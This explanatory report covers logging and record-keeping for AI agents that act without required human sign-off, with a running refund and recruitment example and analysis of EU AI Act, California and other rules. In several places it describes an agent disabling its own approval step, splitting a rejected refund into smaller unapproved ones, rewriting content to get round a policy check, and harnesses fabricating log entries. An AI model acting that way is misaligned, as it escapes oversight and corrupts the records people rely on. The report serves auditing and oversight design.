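# Logging and record-keeping duties for detecting AI agents that act without human sign-off

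## Activity logs, human sign-off and unattended operation

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending email, changing files or moving money. Organisations that run agents often keep an activity log, a time-ordered record that software writes automatically while the agent works. Some laws, including the EU AI Act, require certain organisations to keep one. Many organisations also require human sign-off for some actions, which means that a person must approve a specific action, or a defined batch of actions, before it happens. Unattended operation means that an agent acts without the sign-off or supervision that a law or policy requires. Nobody may notice this at the time, and when a customer complains weeks later or a regulator asks, the log may be the only remaining record of what the agent did. Its value as evidence depends on what it contains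 and who or what wrote it.

Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent can issue refunds of up to $500 on its own, but a supervisor must approve anything larger. Such rules are ordinary. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists authorizing large refunds among the high-risk actions that should trigger human oversight, at least until people have some confidence in the agent. The agent then refunds $1,200 on order 8841, and the shop needs to find out whether a supervisor approved it.

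### The harness and its permission rules

A language model only produces text, so it cannot issue a refund itself. The harness, which is the software that runs the agent, sends the customer's messages to the model and reads the reply. If the reply contains a request to use the refund tool, the harness calls the tool and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components. One is the permission model, which sorts actions into those the agent may take automatically, those that need a user's approval and those it may never take. Another keeps the traces and logs. The same software therefore usually asks for the approval, carries out the action and records both steps.

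The shop could write its $500 rule into the agent's standing instructions as "ask a supervisor before refunding more than $500". The model will probably comply, but Gertler and colleagues class such instructions as text that the model can see, with nothing to enforce it. The shop could instead set the limit in the permission model, so that the harness holds the refund call until a supervisor answers.

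An investigator needs to know which permission rules were in force when an agent acted, because those rules can change during a run. Some coding agents now edit parts of their own harness. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that loosens a test, gives a new tool write access, and then disables the approval step for that tool. Every action after that last edit would appear in the log as permitted.

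### What a log entry contains

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes the list of events that its desktop agent Cowork can export to a customer's own monitoring system. An entry for the refund, built from the kinds of field that Anthropic lists, would look roughly like this:

| Field | Entry for the refund | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | Tuesday 14:32:07, event 57 of the session | Places the refund before or after an approval |
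| Tool | Issue refund | Names the kind of action |
| Arguments | Order 8841, $1,200 | Shows whether the refund crossed the limit |
| Result | Success | Separates a completed call from a failed one |
| Account | m.ortiz@shop.example | Ties the session to a user |
| Approval | Accepted; source: one-time choice by a user | Separates a person's decision from an automatic rule |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a log format omits a field on which a policy depends, nobody can decide from the log whether an action complied, however many events it holds. For example, a log whose entries read only "refund issued, success" cannot show which refunds exceeded $500, even if it has a million entries.

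Default settings can cause such gaps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exports events to a company's own systems only if someone configures it to, and the export omits tool arguments unless an administrator turns them on. Cowork includes the arguments, but its exporter runs inside the same virtual machine as the agent. Where a company restricts outgoing traffic, the network drops exports to any address not on the approved list, so a company that forgot to add its log collector would receive neither events nor an error message.

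### Who can write the record

The conversation, the tool call and the supervisor's click all pass through the harness, so it can log more of the refund than any other component, but it is also what is being investigated. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is named after the courtroom rule that a party's statement about its own conduct does not prove that conduct, and it applies the rule to any log that only the harness has written.

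Other parties see less but have no part in running the agent. The model provider, the company that serves the language model, can store a copy of every request and reply. That copy would include the model's output requesting a $1,200 refund and the result the harness returned, but it would not show whether a supervisor was at the keyboard.

An authorization server is a separate system that issues permissions. The supervisor signs in to it and approves the refund. The server then issues a grant, which it records in its own log, and the agent presents that grant to the payment system. The payment system keeps its own record of the money leaving. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a working draft intended as information and not as a standard, observes that such payment logs typically capture an event such as "payment executed" with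 no link to any approval, so they can prove that the refund was paid without showing whether anyone signed off on it.

An independent record is an account of the same events from a component or party that the agent and its harness do not control. The shop's grant log and payment log qualify only if the agent's credentials do not allow it to edit them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logging that resists tampering by agent systems, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). Independence has limits, and Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design cannot help if the receiving service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

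### Four situations behind one refund

Suppose the payment log confirms the $1,200 refund and the investigator turns to the harness's log for the approval. Any of these could be the truth:

- **Approval given.** The supervisor approved the refund beforehand, and the log contains the approval.
- **Approval refused or never sought.** The supervisor declined, or never saw a request, and the agent paid anyway. This is unattended operation.
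- **Approval given but not recorded.** The supervisor agreed, perhaps by telephone, or clicked a button and the harness failed to log the click.
- **Approval recorded but never given.** The log contains an approval that no person made.

The harness's log alone cannot establish whether a supervisor approved an agent's action. An approval entry may record a real approval, or a fault or a forger may have produced it. A missing entry may mean that the agent skipped the supervisor or that the supervisor's approval wasn't logged. Unapproved action is easy to identify when an accurate log shows a rejection directly before a payment.

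A log can misrepresent human approval without anyone acting in bad faith, as Claude Code's log shows. It records each permission decision as "accept" or "reject", along with a source. The source "config" means that the software applied a rule without asking anyone. When a user at an interactive prompt allows file edits for the rest of the session, the log attributes that one choice to the user and marks every later edit it covers as "config", without indicating which rule applied. A later edit that a person approved in advance therefore looks the same as one that a blanket setting let through. The log has also attributed decisions to users who did not make them. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged certain failures of the permission prompt as rejections by the user. A false rejection stops an action, but the same kind of bug on the accepting side would record an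 approval that nobody gave.

A log can mislead by omitting context, even when every entry is accurate. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval for the new version. If the log keeps only the final email, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary run from an attempt to get round the policy. In the shop, the equivalent would be a $1,200 refund that a supervisor rejected, followed by three $400 refunds that needed no approval.

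### Proving that an approval is missing

An investigator needs only one trustworthy record to show that the supervisor approved an agent's action. Showing that nobody approved it is harder, because failing to find a record is strong evidence only if the archive reliably contains every approval.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) states that where a violation consists of a missing grant, the log that should hold the grant must be complete for the relevant period. That period can start well before the refund. If the shop lets supervisors approve refunds in batches, a grant from Monday might cover a payment on Tuesday, so Tuesday's log alone would not be enough. If the grant log has no gaps over the whole period and contains no grant that covers the refund, the investigator can conclude that the refund broke the shop's rule. If the server lost an hour of data in that period,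 the investigator can't tell whether the refund broke the rule, because the lost data may have included the approval.

Nian and colleagues face the same difficulty in measuring how much of an agent's run a log covers, because their measure does not by itself distinguish a step that never occurred from one that occurred but was not logged. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each step, and consider the problem open. Markers would help with unintentional gaps, since a log that shows the approval step opening and closing with no answer is far more informative than one that shows nothing. But the harness would write the markers too. It is more reliable to have the receiving system check for the grant before it acts, as Zhao and colleagues recommend in general terms. If the payment system rejects every refund above $500 that arrives without a valid grant, a large refund with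 no grant can only mean that the check failed, that something bypassed it, or that the grant log has lost an entry.

### Integrity and completeness

Dai and colleagues sort false records into rewrites, omissions and fabrications. A rewrite alters an entry, for example by changing $1,200 to $120. An omission leaves out an entry, such as a refund. A fabrication adds an event that never took place, such as a supervisor's approval. In their experiments, readers who had only the record often missed such changes.

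A log has integrity if its entries have not changed since they were written, and it is complete if every relevant event was recorded. A log with perfect integrity can still be badly incomplete, because integrity concerns only the entries that the harness wrote. A log can also be complete and unaltered but false, if the harness fabricates an approval when it writes the entry. Such a log lacks what financial auditors call occurrence, which means that the recorded events really happened.

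The usual technical protections concern integrity, and they rest on three devices.

A **hash** is a short string of characters that a mathematical function computes from a file or a log entry. The same input always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change to the input gives a different one. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second input with the same hash. Anyone who kept the hash of entry 57 can therefore check later whether that entry has changed.

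A **hash chain** links the log entries by including in each one the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 57, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 58. Someone who controls the whole log can hide the edit by recomputing the hashes stored in every later entry. To detect this, an outside party must hold a copy of a later hash, which auditors call a checkpoint.

A signer creates a **digital signature** by combining an entry with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. If the harness holds the secret key, the signature proves that the harness signed the entry.

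Nian and colleagues rank protection on a scale that starts at none and rises through append-only logs, in which nobody can delete or reorder entries, to hash-chained and then signed logs. Logs in the upper part of the scale are tamper-evident, meaning that later changes are possible but detectable. Stronger protection does not show that a log is complete or that the events in it occurred. When Dai and colleagues made a harness write false entries as it ran, the harness's own hash chain still verified. To find omitted or false entries, an investigator has to compare the log with an independent record. For example, the investigator could find a refund that the harness left out by checking the payment system's list of refunds, and an approval that it made up by checking a complete grant log.

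### What a recorded click proves

Even if all of that holds and the log correctly records that "Approve" was pressed at 14:31 under the supervisor's account, it does not establish who pressed it. Colleagues share passwords and leave computers unlocked. The agent may also run under the same account. When a developer starts a Claude Code session, Claude Code attributes every command and file edit to that developer's identity, so the account field does not distinguish the developer from the agent.

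Requiring a grant from a separate server narrows this gap. In a non-binding draft on agent authorization, the internet standards body IETF (2026) states that a confirmation in the agent's own interface is not authorization by itself, and that developers must tie it to a grant from the authorization server. In one method in the draft, the supervisor receives a notification by phone and approves the request in an authenticator app, so the agent never handles the login details. Someone who borrowed the phone could still approve in the supervisor's place, but an agent with access to the supervisor's browser session could not.

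The approval must also cover the action the agent took. In Claude Code, a permission decision can rewrite the tool's input, so the arguments logged with the decision may differ from those logged with the result. A reviewer can check a refund approval against the payment if it names the order and the amount, but not if it records only "refund: yes".

A click or a grant does not show what the supervisor understood. Someone who approves eighty refunds in an afternoon may stop reading them, and each approval will look as sound in the log as one made after ten minutes with the order history. Claude Code's optional tracing feature measures how long each tool call waited for a permission decision. A one-second wait on a disputed $1,200 refund would suggest that nobody opened the file. A long wait is weaker evidence that the supervisor reviewed the request, because they may have been away from the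 desk.

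## The EU AI Act's duties to record and keep logs

Claude Code exports its log only if someone configures it to, and many organisations have no legal reason to do so. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, makes some logging mandatory, but only for high-risk AI systems. Providers must build in automatic logging, and both providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal non-professional activity. As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet.

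### Which agents count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include recruitment, exam grading, credit scoring and some tasks in policing, border control and the courts. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices and lifts. An AI system that is a safety component of a product covered by these laws is high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment before sale.

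Many agents now in commercial use fit neither description. Annex III does not list handling customer complaints, as the online shop's refund agent does, or writing code, booking travel or answering a company's email. Article 12, the Act's logging rule, would therefore not require the shop to record anything, however large the refunds its agent paid without human approval.

Article 6(3) also exempts a system used in an Annex III field if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. An agent that scores job applicants profiles them, so its provider could not use the exemption.

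*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act and narrowed the product route. An AI system used solely for user assistance, automation or convenience is not a safety component under the amendment unless its failure would endanger someone. The Act also no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements, including one on keeping logs, to the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. For the remaining Annex I products, the Commission can limit certain duties where product law already protects people equally well. These include the provider's logging and log-keeping duties but not the deployer's.

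Classification depends on the purpose that the provider intends, which creates a risk for companies that repurpose general office agents. If an employer buys an agent sold for summarising documents and uses it to rank job applicants, the employer has changed the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25 it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's logging duties. The original vendor must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers were not to turn its product into a high-risk system. If the vendor did so, the employer must provide compliant logging without that help, for a harness that it did not write and may be unable to change.

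### When the duties start

The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

Systems already on the market have longer to comply. Under the amendment's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the cut-off date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Vendors of agents may replace the underlying language model several times a year, and the recital gives no example that would settle whether this counts as a significant change. If regulators decide it does, the exemption will be short for agents. If they don't, a recruitment agent launched in November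 2027 could run for years without the logging that a competitor launched in January 2028 must have.

### What Article 12 requires a system to record

The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page is short. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logging must enable the recording of events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
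- helping the provider with post-market monitoring, which means collecting data on how the system performs after sale;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation.

For most high-risk systems, Article 12 requires nothing further and does not list fields to record. The provider decides which events are relevant, but traceability must be appropriate to the system's intended purpose.

The Act sets a fixed minimum for log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a police watchlist. The log must be able to show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The last item is there because Article 14(5) requires human sign-off. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed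 it, although EU or national law can waive the second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Even here, the required entries do not prove a sign-off. A log could meet the minimum by naming two officers as involved in verifying a match, without recording whether or when each of them confirmed it. If police stopped the person, an investigator would need those times to tell whether both confirmations came first. The four listed items do not include the times, though a careful provider would record them.

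### Oversight without a duty to log approval

For every other high-risk system, the Act requires human oversight without requiring anyone to approve individual actions. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by disregarding or reversing its output and by stopping it. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruitment agent that rejects applicants on its own might satisfy both articles if a trained recruiter watches it on a dashboard and can stop it. In that case, the deployer would have no sign-off to record, and running the agent without one would not by itself break the Act.

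A sign-off duty can still arise indirectly, through the instructions for use. Article 14 lets the provider assign some oversight measures to the deployer. If the provider of a recruitment agent writes in its instructions that a recruiter must approve each rejection, Article 26(1) obliges the employer to follow them, and Article 26(5) obliges it to monitor the system on the basis of the same instructions. Article 12 requires that the system be able to log events relevant to this monitoring, and an employer could hardly monitor compliance with an approval rule using a log that omits approvals.

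This is the best argument that the Act requires some systems to log sign-offs, and it seems a good one, but it depends on the provider having made approval part of the instructions. If the approval rule comes only from the employer's own policy, the third step is much weaker, because the provider did not know of the rule when it designed the log. A provider could also reply that the deployer can monitor approvals by other means, such as a weekly spot check. No court or regulator has had to decide the point, since the duties do not yet apply. One criticism is that Article 12 names no record that would settle a claim of human approval.

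A second gap in the wording is that no sentence in Articles 12, 19 or 26 states outright that logging must be switched on. Article 12 requires a system to allow automatic logging, and other articles require people to keep the logs it generates. A regulator would probably reject the argument that logging can stay off, because that would make the retention duties pointless. An employer that turned logging off would also breach Article 26(1) if the system's instructions required it to stay on. But readers still have to infer the duty to record, and any later investigation depends on that duty.

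### Altered and missing entries

Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not require logs to be complete or to use hash chains, signatures or any other tamper-evident design. They also do not require an independent record.

Two other rules come close to requiring that logs be protected from tampering. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter their use, output or performance. The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, requires manufacturers to protect stored data from changes that the user has not authorised. Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Both rules are aimed at intruders. But in a dispute over whether an agent acted without approval, the people with most reason to alter the log are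 the deployer's own staff or the vendor, who have authorised access. The agent's harness may also have written a false entry to begin with.

### Logs "under their control"

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate automatically, "to the extent such logs are under their control" (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) imposes the same duty on deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep them as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

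Neither article defines control. Physical possession would surely count, and a contractual right to decide when someone else deletes the data presumably would too. It is doubtful that a right only to view a dashboard would count. The articles also do not specify when the six months start, though the date of each entry is the natural starting point.

For example, a logistics company uses a recruitment agent that a software vendor built, sells under its own name and runs on its own servers. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider and the logistics company is the deployer. The agent reads applications, scores them and emails rejections, using a third company's language model, which it accesses over the internet. The logistics company's policy and the vendor's instructions both require a recruiter to approve each batch of rejections before it goes out. The agent rejects an applicant on 3 March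 2028. On 10 August, just over five months later, she asks whether a person approved the decision.

| Record | Holder | Who must keep it under Articles 19 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's log of scores, emails and recruiters' clicks | Vendor | Vendor |
| A copy of that log that the employer exported | Employer | Employer |
| Requests to the language model and its replies | Model company | Nobody, unless the vendor controls the copy |
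| The recruiter's sign-ins to the company network | Employer | Nobody |
| Rejection emails on the company's mail server | Employer | Nobody |

The last two rows follow from the words "automatically generated by that high-risk AI system" in Article 26(6). A company's login system and mail server are not part of the recruitment agent, so the employer may delete their records whenever its own policy or another law allows. The Act's retention duty therefore covers the log that the agent's own harness produces but leaves out most of the independent records that could contradict it. For example, if the agent's log shows that a recruiter approved the batch at 09:12, but the sign-in records show that she was on leave with no session open, the approval is suspect.

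### If a company deletes the data after 30 days

Suppose the vendor deletes all customer logs after 30 days under its standard terms. The agent's log from 3 March would be gone by early April, four months before the applicant wrote. The vendor would have broken Article 19, because it is the provider and the log was on its own servers. The article allows a shorter period only where EU or national law provides for one, so the vendor's contract terms would not excuse the deletion.

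The employer's position is less clear. If the vendor never gave it access to the log, the log was not under its control, and it broke no retention duty. If the vendor's website offered an export button for those 30 days and the employer never used it, a regulator could argue that the employer had control during that time and failed to exercise it. The employer could answer that Article 26(6) requires it to keep logs it controls, not to collect them. The instructions for use might settle this dispute, since Article 13 requires them to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect and store the logs. An employer that ignored a clear instruction to export every month would struggle to show that it complied with Article 26(1), whatever "control" means.

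If the model company, rather than the vendor, deletes its records after 30 days, Article 19 does not bind it, because it supplies a component and is not the provider of the recruitment agent. The requests and replies need not be lost, since they all pass through the vendor's harness, which can save its own copy. The same applies from the first day if the model company retains nothing, which some customers prefer for privacy. In both cases, the investigator loses the model company's independent copy, which could have revealed gaps or changes in the vendor's log but not a missing approval.

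The vendor could obtain six months of the model company's stored requests through a written agreement. Article 25(4), as amended, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in such an agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The article does not mention retention, though, and a vendor whose own harness logs everything would struggle to argue that it needs the model company's copy to meet Article 19. The duty does not apply to suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models.

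A vendor that itself keeps no logs, perhaps advertising this as a privacy feature, is in the worst legal position. If its product cannot log, it breaches Article 12. If the product can log but the vendor has turned logging off, the case against the vendor rests on the inferred duty to record. In practice, though, the vendor is in the best position, because the applicant gets no answer in either case.

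If the vendor instead sells software that the employer installs on its own machines, Article 19 has nothing to apply to, and the employer whose conduct the applicant is questioning holds the only log. If the vendor hosts the software, the log is at least with a company that did not make the decision about her, although a vendor has its own reasons to hide a failed approval step.

### Access for authorities, and fines

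Article 21 requires a provider to give a national authority access to logs under the provider's control on a reasoned request. Deployers have a broader and vaguer duty to cooperate with authorities in any action concerning the system. They must also immediately inform the provider and the authorities of a serious incident. Under Article 73, a provider investigating such an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This protects logs only by implication, since the rule is about altering the system.

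Which authority would ask depends on who made the language model. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group provides both the model and the system. In the example, the vendor buys its model from another company, so a national authority would supervise the vendor. The employer is outside the vendor's group, so it would answer to a national authority even if the vendor had made the model itself.

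The applicant has no right under Article 21 to see the log. Under Article 86, she can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision. She can also use data-protection law to request the personal data held about her, which may include log entries. Both requests go to organisations with an interest in how they are answered, and she cannot inspect the rest of the log to check whether anything was left out.

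Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers and deployers that breach their duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a vendor with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Smaller firms face the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, such as a doctored log, carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

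These fines can put a vendor that logs sign-offs at greater risk than one that doesn't. A vendor that logs every approval but loses the entries in the fourth month has clearly broken Article 19, while one that never designed its log to include approvals can argue that Article 12 did not require them. The Act does not require authorities to presume that an approval is missing when its log is missing, and EU product-liability rules deal separately with a party's failure to produce evidence.

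### What the draft standards add

The Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the Act's general wording into technical requirements. Companies need not follow the resulting standards, but once the EU publishes a reference to one in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. The standards may therefore determine in practice what most logs contain.

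Two draft standards cover logging. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical base and the European one, prEN 18229-1, adapts it to the AI Act. Neither is finished. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026, and prEN 18229-1 went out for public comment (the "enquiry" stage) on 28 May 2026. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed both as under development, along with a companion draft on human oversight. By October, only one standard written for the Act's high-risk rules, on quality management, had been published, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. The standards bodies had by then missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

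The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), defines an "event" to include an expected change that does not occur. Under that definition, if an agent sends a batch before a recruiter has approved it, the system could log the missing approval as an event, and an investigator would not have to infer it from the absence of an entry. The draft does not require such entries for approvals in general. Its contents list includes a clause on the people involved in reviewing results only under remote biometric identification, as in Article 12.

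For the purposes of Article 12, traceability means being able to reconstruct enough of how a system was functioning from its logs for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and that it stayed within its intended purpose. An agent that sends rejections without the required approval might pass the first check and fail the second if the approval was part of the intended conditions of use. If only the employer's policy required approval, the agent would pass both.

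The draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", so the term covers missing entries as well as altered ones. This wider definition would help if the draft's clause on log protection required proof that nothing is missing, but the definition alone does not require it. The draft's retention rules do go beyond the Act's. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must plan to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its source, which may take far longer than six months.

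The international draft comes closer to covering sign-offs. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version that went to a vote in November 2025, sorts the triggers for a log entry into ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The German electrical engineering association VDE, in *EU AI Act* (2025), summarises the third group as interventions by users or operators. A recruiter who stops a batch has plainly intervened, and one who clicks "approve" arguably has too, but a provider could build a log that records only overrides and corrections. An empty entry could then mean either that the recruiter approved or that nobody looked.

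According to VDE, the draft also calls for rules on who may read, write or delete logs and sets conditions for third-party access. It includes a clause on monitoring the logging component for anomalies, which could reveal that the logger has stopped working. Under the draft, a logging component can also forward information to other systems, so an employer could receive its own copy as the agent runs. Forwarding is optional, however, so providers could follow the draft without offering it.

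Weak points in these drafts may last for some time. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final formal vote on AI Act standards that pass the enquiry stage, and to deal with comments from that stage in the next version. The first version of prEN 18229-1 could therefore appear without a requirement for approval entries, even if a critic rightly called for one in the summer of 2026. The catalogue lists the draft for publication on 30 May 2027, six months before the Annex III duties begin.

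### The Spanish regulator's advice

Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a guide to records that is more concrete than the Act (AESIA, 2025). The guide, dated 10 December 2025, has no legal force, and the agency plans to revise it because of the 2026 amendment. Its general list of useful fields includes the date and time of each action, the model version, the inputs and outputs, and the identity of the user or system that logged the event.

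One worked example in AESIA's guide is a system that helps an employer decide whom to promote. AESIA suggests that the log identify the user who performed each action and include the assessors' scores and comments, the promotion decision and the reasons for it. The stated aim is to detect discrimination, but such a log would also answer much of the rejected applicant's question. It would show who took each step and when, and a written justification is harder to give without thinking than a click. The guide presents this log as an illustration and leaves each organisation to choose its own fields, so an employer that recorded less would not be departing from the agency's advice.

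AESIA's guide lists integrity and authenticity among the principles of record management. Records should be accurate, complete and free of unauthorised changes, and the system should have generated them legitimately. The guide's practical advice is mostly to restrict who can access the records and to log each visit with the person's identity, permission level and location. It also advises organisations to keep redundant copies and let people work from a copy so that the original stays unchanged. Its recommendations don't include hash chains or signatures, so an insider with the right permissions could change an entry, and only the access log or a surviving copy would reveal the change.

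AESIA's most useful suggestion for a dispute over approval is in the promotion example, where it proposes having an independent professional who neither develops nor administers the AI system capture the records. That would make it harder for the team running an agent to leave out an inconvenient event. However, the same example lets the system administrator manage storage, so this independence may not last after the records are captured.

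### Six months against data protection

A log that can settle the applicant's question contains personal data about her and the recruiter. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. The AI Act does not override this limit. Articles 19 and 26(6) are explicitly subject to data-protection law, and the 2026 amendment restates that the Act does not affect the GDPR.

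For the first six months, the two laws are mostly compatible. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period and allows data to be kept where the law requires it. An applicant who asked the vendor to erase her log entries in the second month would probably fail, because the right to erasure does not apply where there is such a legal duty. The exception in the AI Act could still matter where a specific EU or national law requires earlier deletion. The Act itself contains one such rule. If a judge or other authority refuses to authorise the use of remote biometric identification to find a suspect, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use. Depending on how they do this, they could also delete entries showing who ran the search before the refusal.

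The conflict starts once the six months are over. A cautious data-protection officer might delete all the logs on the first permitted day. If an applicant then complained in October instead of August, the employer and the vendor would both have lawfully destroyed the evidence. The employer could defend a longer period, since the AI Act requires one appropriate to the system's purpose and rejected applicants may need time to discover discrimination and bring a claim. But it would have to justify the length with more than the chance that the logs might be useful one day. AESIA advises organisations to authorise and document every deletion and to keep anything that is part of a legal process, but that safeguard helps only someone who complains before the deletion date.

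An employer can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of the log for different lengths of time. It might delete the applicant's CV and the agent's notes on her after six months but keep a short approval record for longer. That record would contain an application number, the time, the recruiter's account and the decision. If it also held a hash of the CV, the applicant could later resubmit the file and show that it was the one the agent had rejected. The short record would still be personal data for as long as the employer could link the number to her, but it would intrude much less on her privacy and so be easier to justify.

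A log of every approval, with times and names, is also a detailed record of the recruiter's working day, so the recruiter has rights here too. VDE's summary of the international draft lists user IDs among the details to log "where privacy permits". A cautious employer might therefore replace the recruiter's name with a generic account such as "HR team". The log would then show only that someone with access to that account had approved the rejection, and nobody would know whom to ask about it.

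## Record-keeping rules in California, China and Singapore

Suppose the logistics company also uses its recruitment agent in Los Angeles, Shanghai and Singapore, and a recruiter in each office is supposed to approve every batch of rejections. In California the company must keep the agent's data for four years, compared with at least six months in the EU. In China it must keep network logs for six months, whether or not it uses AI. Neither California's regulations nor China's Cybersecurity Law requires a log to show who approved an action. Singapore offers the most detailed advice on what an agent's log should contain, but companies don't have to follow it.

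### California: four years of automated-decision data

California's rule is part of its employment-discrimination law. The state's Civil Rights Council wrote it, and it took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). It covers decisions such as hiring and promotion, so it would not apply to the online shop's refunds.

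These regulations define an automated-decision system as a computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or "facilitates human decision making" about one. California's rule therefore covers an agent even if a recruiter approves every rejection, but Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025) notes that some other state laws apply only where no human takes part. Word processors and spreadsheets are exempt as long as they don't make the decision, but general chatbots may not be. The California Employers Association's *AI and Employee Data* (2026) argues that the rule could cover a manager's use of ChatGPT to draft the reasons for a dismissal, in which case the employer would have to keep the prompts and replies.

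Orrick's *California’s New AI Employment Rules* (2025) describes two kinds of data that employers must keep. The first is any data used in the system or resulting from it, including data about individual applicants and data that reflects employment decisions or outcomes. For an applicant in Los Angeles, that means her CV, the agent's score and the rejection. The second is data used to develop or customise the system for a particular employer, such as past hiring records that the vendor used to tune the agent for the logistics company. An earlier draft of the rules also covered all the data used to train the underlying model (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, 2025).

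The four years run from the creation of the record or from the personnel action, whichever is later. If the agent rejects the applicant on 3 March 2028, the company must keep her data until at least 3 March 2032.

### Whether the recruiter's approval counts

A recorded approval is very likely covered by the definition of automated-decision data, although the definition does not mention reviewers or approvals. If the recruiter clicks "approve" in the agent's interface and the agent then sends the rejections, the click is data that the system used. The retention clause also covers other records that deal with an employment practice and affect an applicant's or employee's benefits. An email from the recruiter approving the batch would fit that description even if it never passed through the agent.

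An approval that nobody wrote down is a harder case. California's rule requires companies to preserve records, but unlike the EU's rule for high-risk systems, it does not require a system to be able to log events automatically. If the recruiter approves a batch by telephone, the company has no record of the approval to preserve. It must keep the outcome ("rejected, 3 March"), but that entry would look the same if the agent had sent the batch without asking anyone.

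A company could try to exploit this by setting the harness to save as little as possible, then arguing that the agent's notes on an applicant disappeared when the session closed and so never became a record. A regulator could answer that the notes were data resulting from the system and that the company chose to destroy them. The regulator's reading fits the wording better, since the definition refers to "any data" and not to stored files. However, the Council's rules give no guidance on data that exists for only a few seconds.

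The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated Decision Systems* (2025) counts software that targets job advertisements as an automated-decision system. But for record-keeping purposes, its definition of "applicant" excludes people who didn't apply because discrimination deterred them. If an agent steered advertisements away from older drivers without anyone's approval, the employer might not have to keep records about the drivers who never applied.

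### Who must keep the data, and what happens if it is gone

The duty applies to employers, employment agencies and labour organisations. Windes' *AI in Hiring* puts the threshold for employers at five employees, and adds that an employer is responsible for a discriminatory result even when a vendor operates the tool.

The vendor may also have a duty to keep the data. The Council dropped a proposal to impose that duty on everyone who sells or provides such a system, but the regulations treat a company as the employer's agent, in the legal sense of a representative, if it carries out a function that employers traditionally perform, and the listed functions include screening applicants. A vendor that hosts the recruitment agent and screens applicants for the logistics company could therefore have to keep the data, while one that only sells the software would not. California's test depends more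 on what a company does, whereas the EU's is whether the logs are under the company's control. An employer still needs access to the vendor's copy, and Data Protection Report suggests a contract term that covers retaining or returning the data.

The regulations don't require hash chains, signatures or any other protection against editing. Changing an entry would arguably breach the duty to preserve it.

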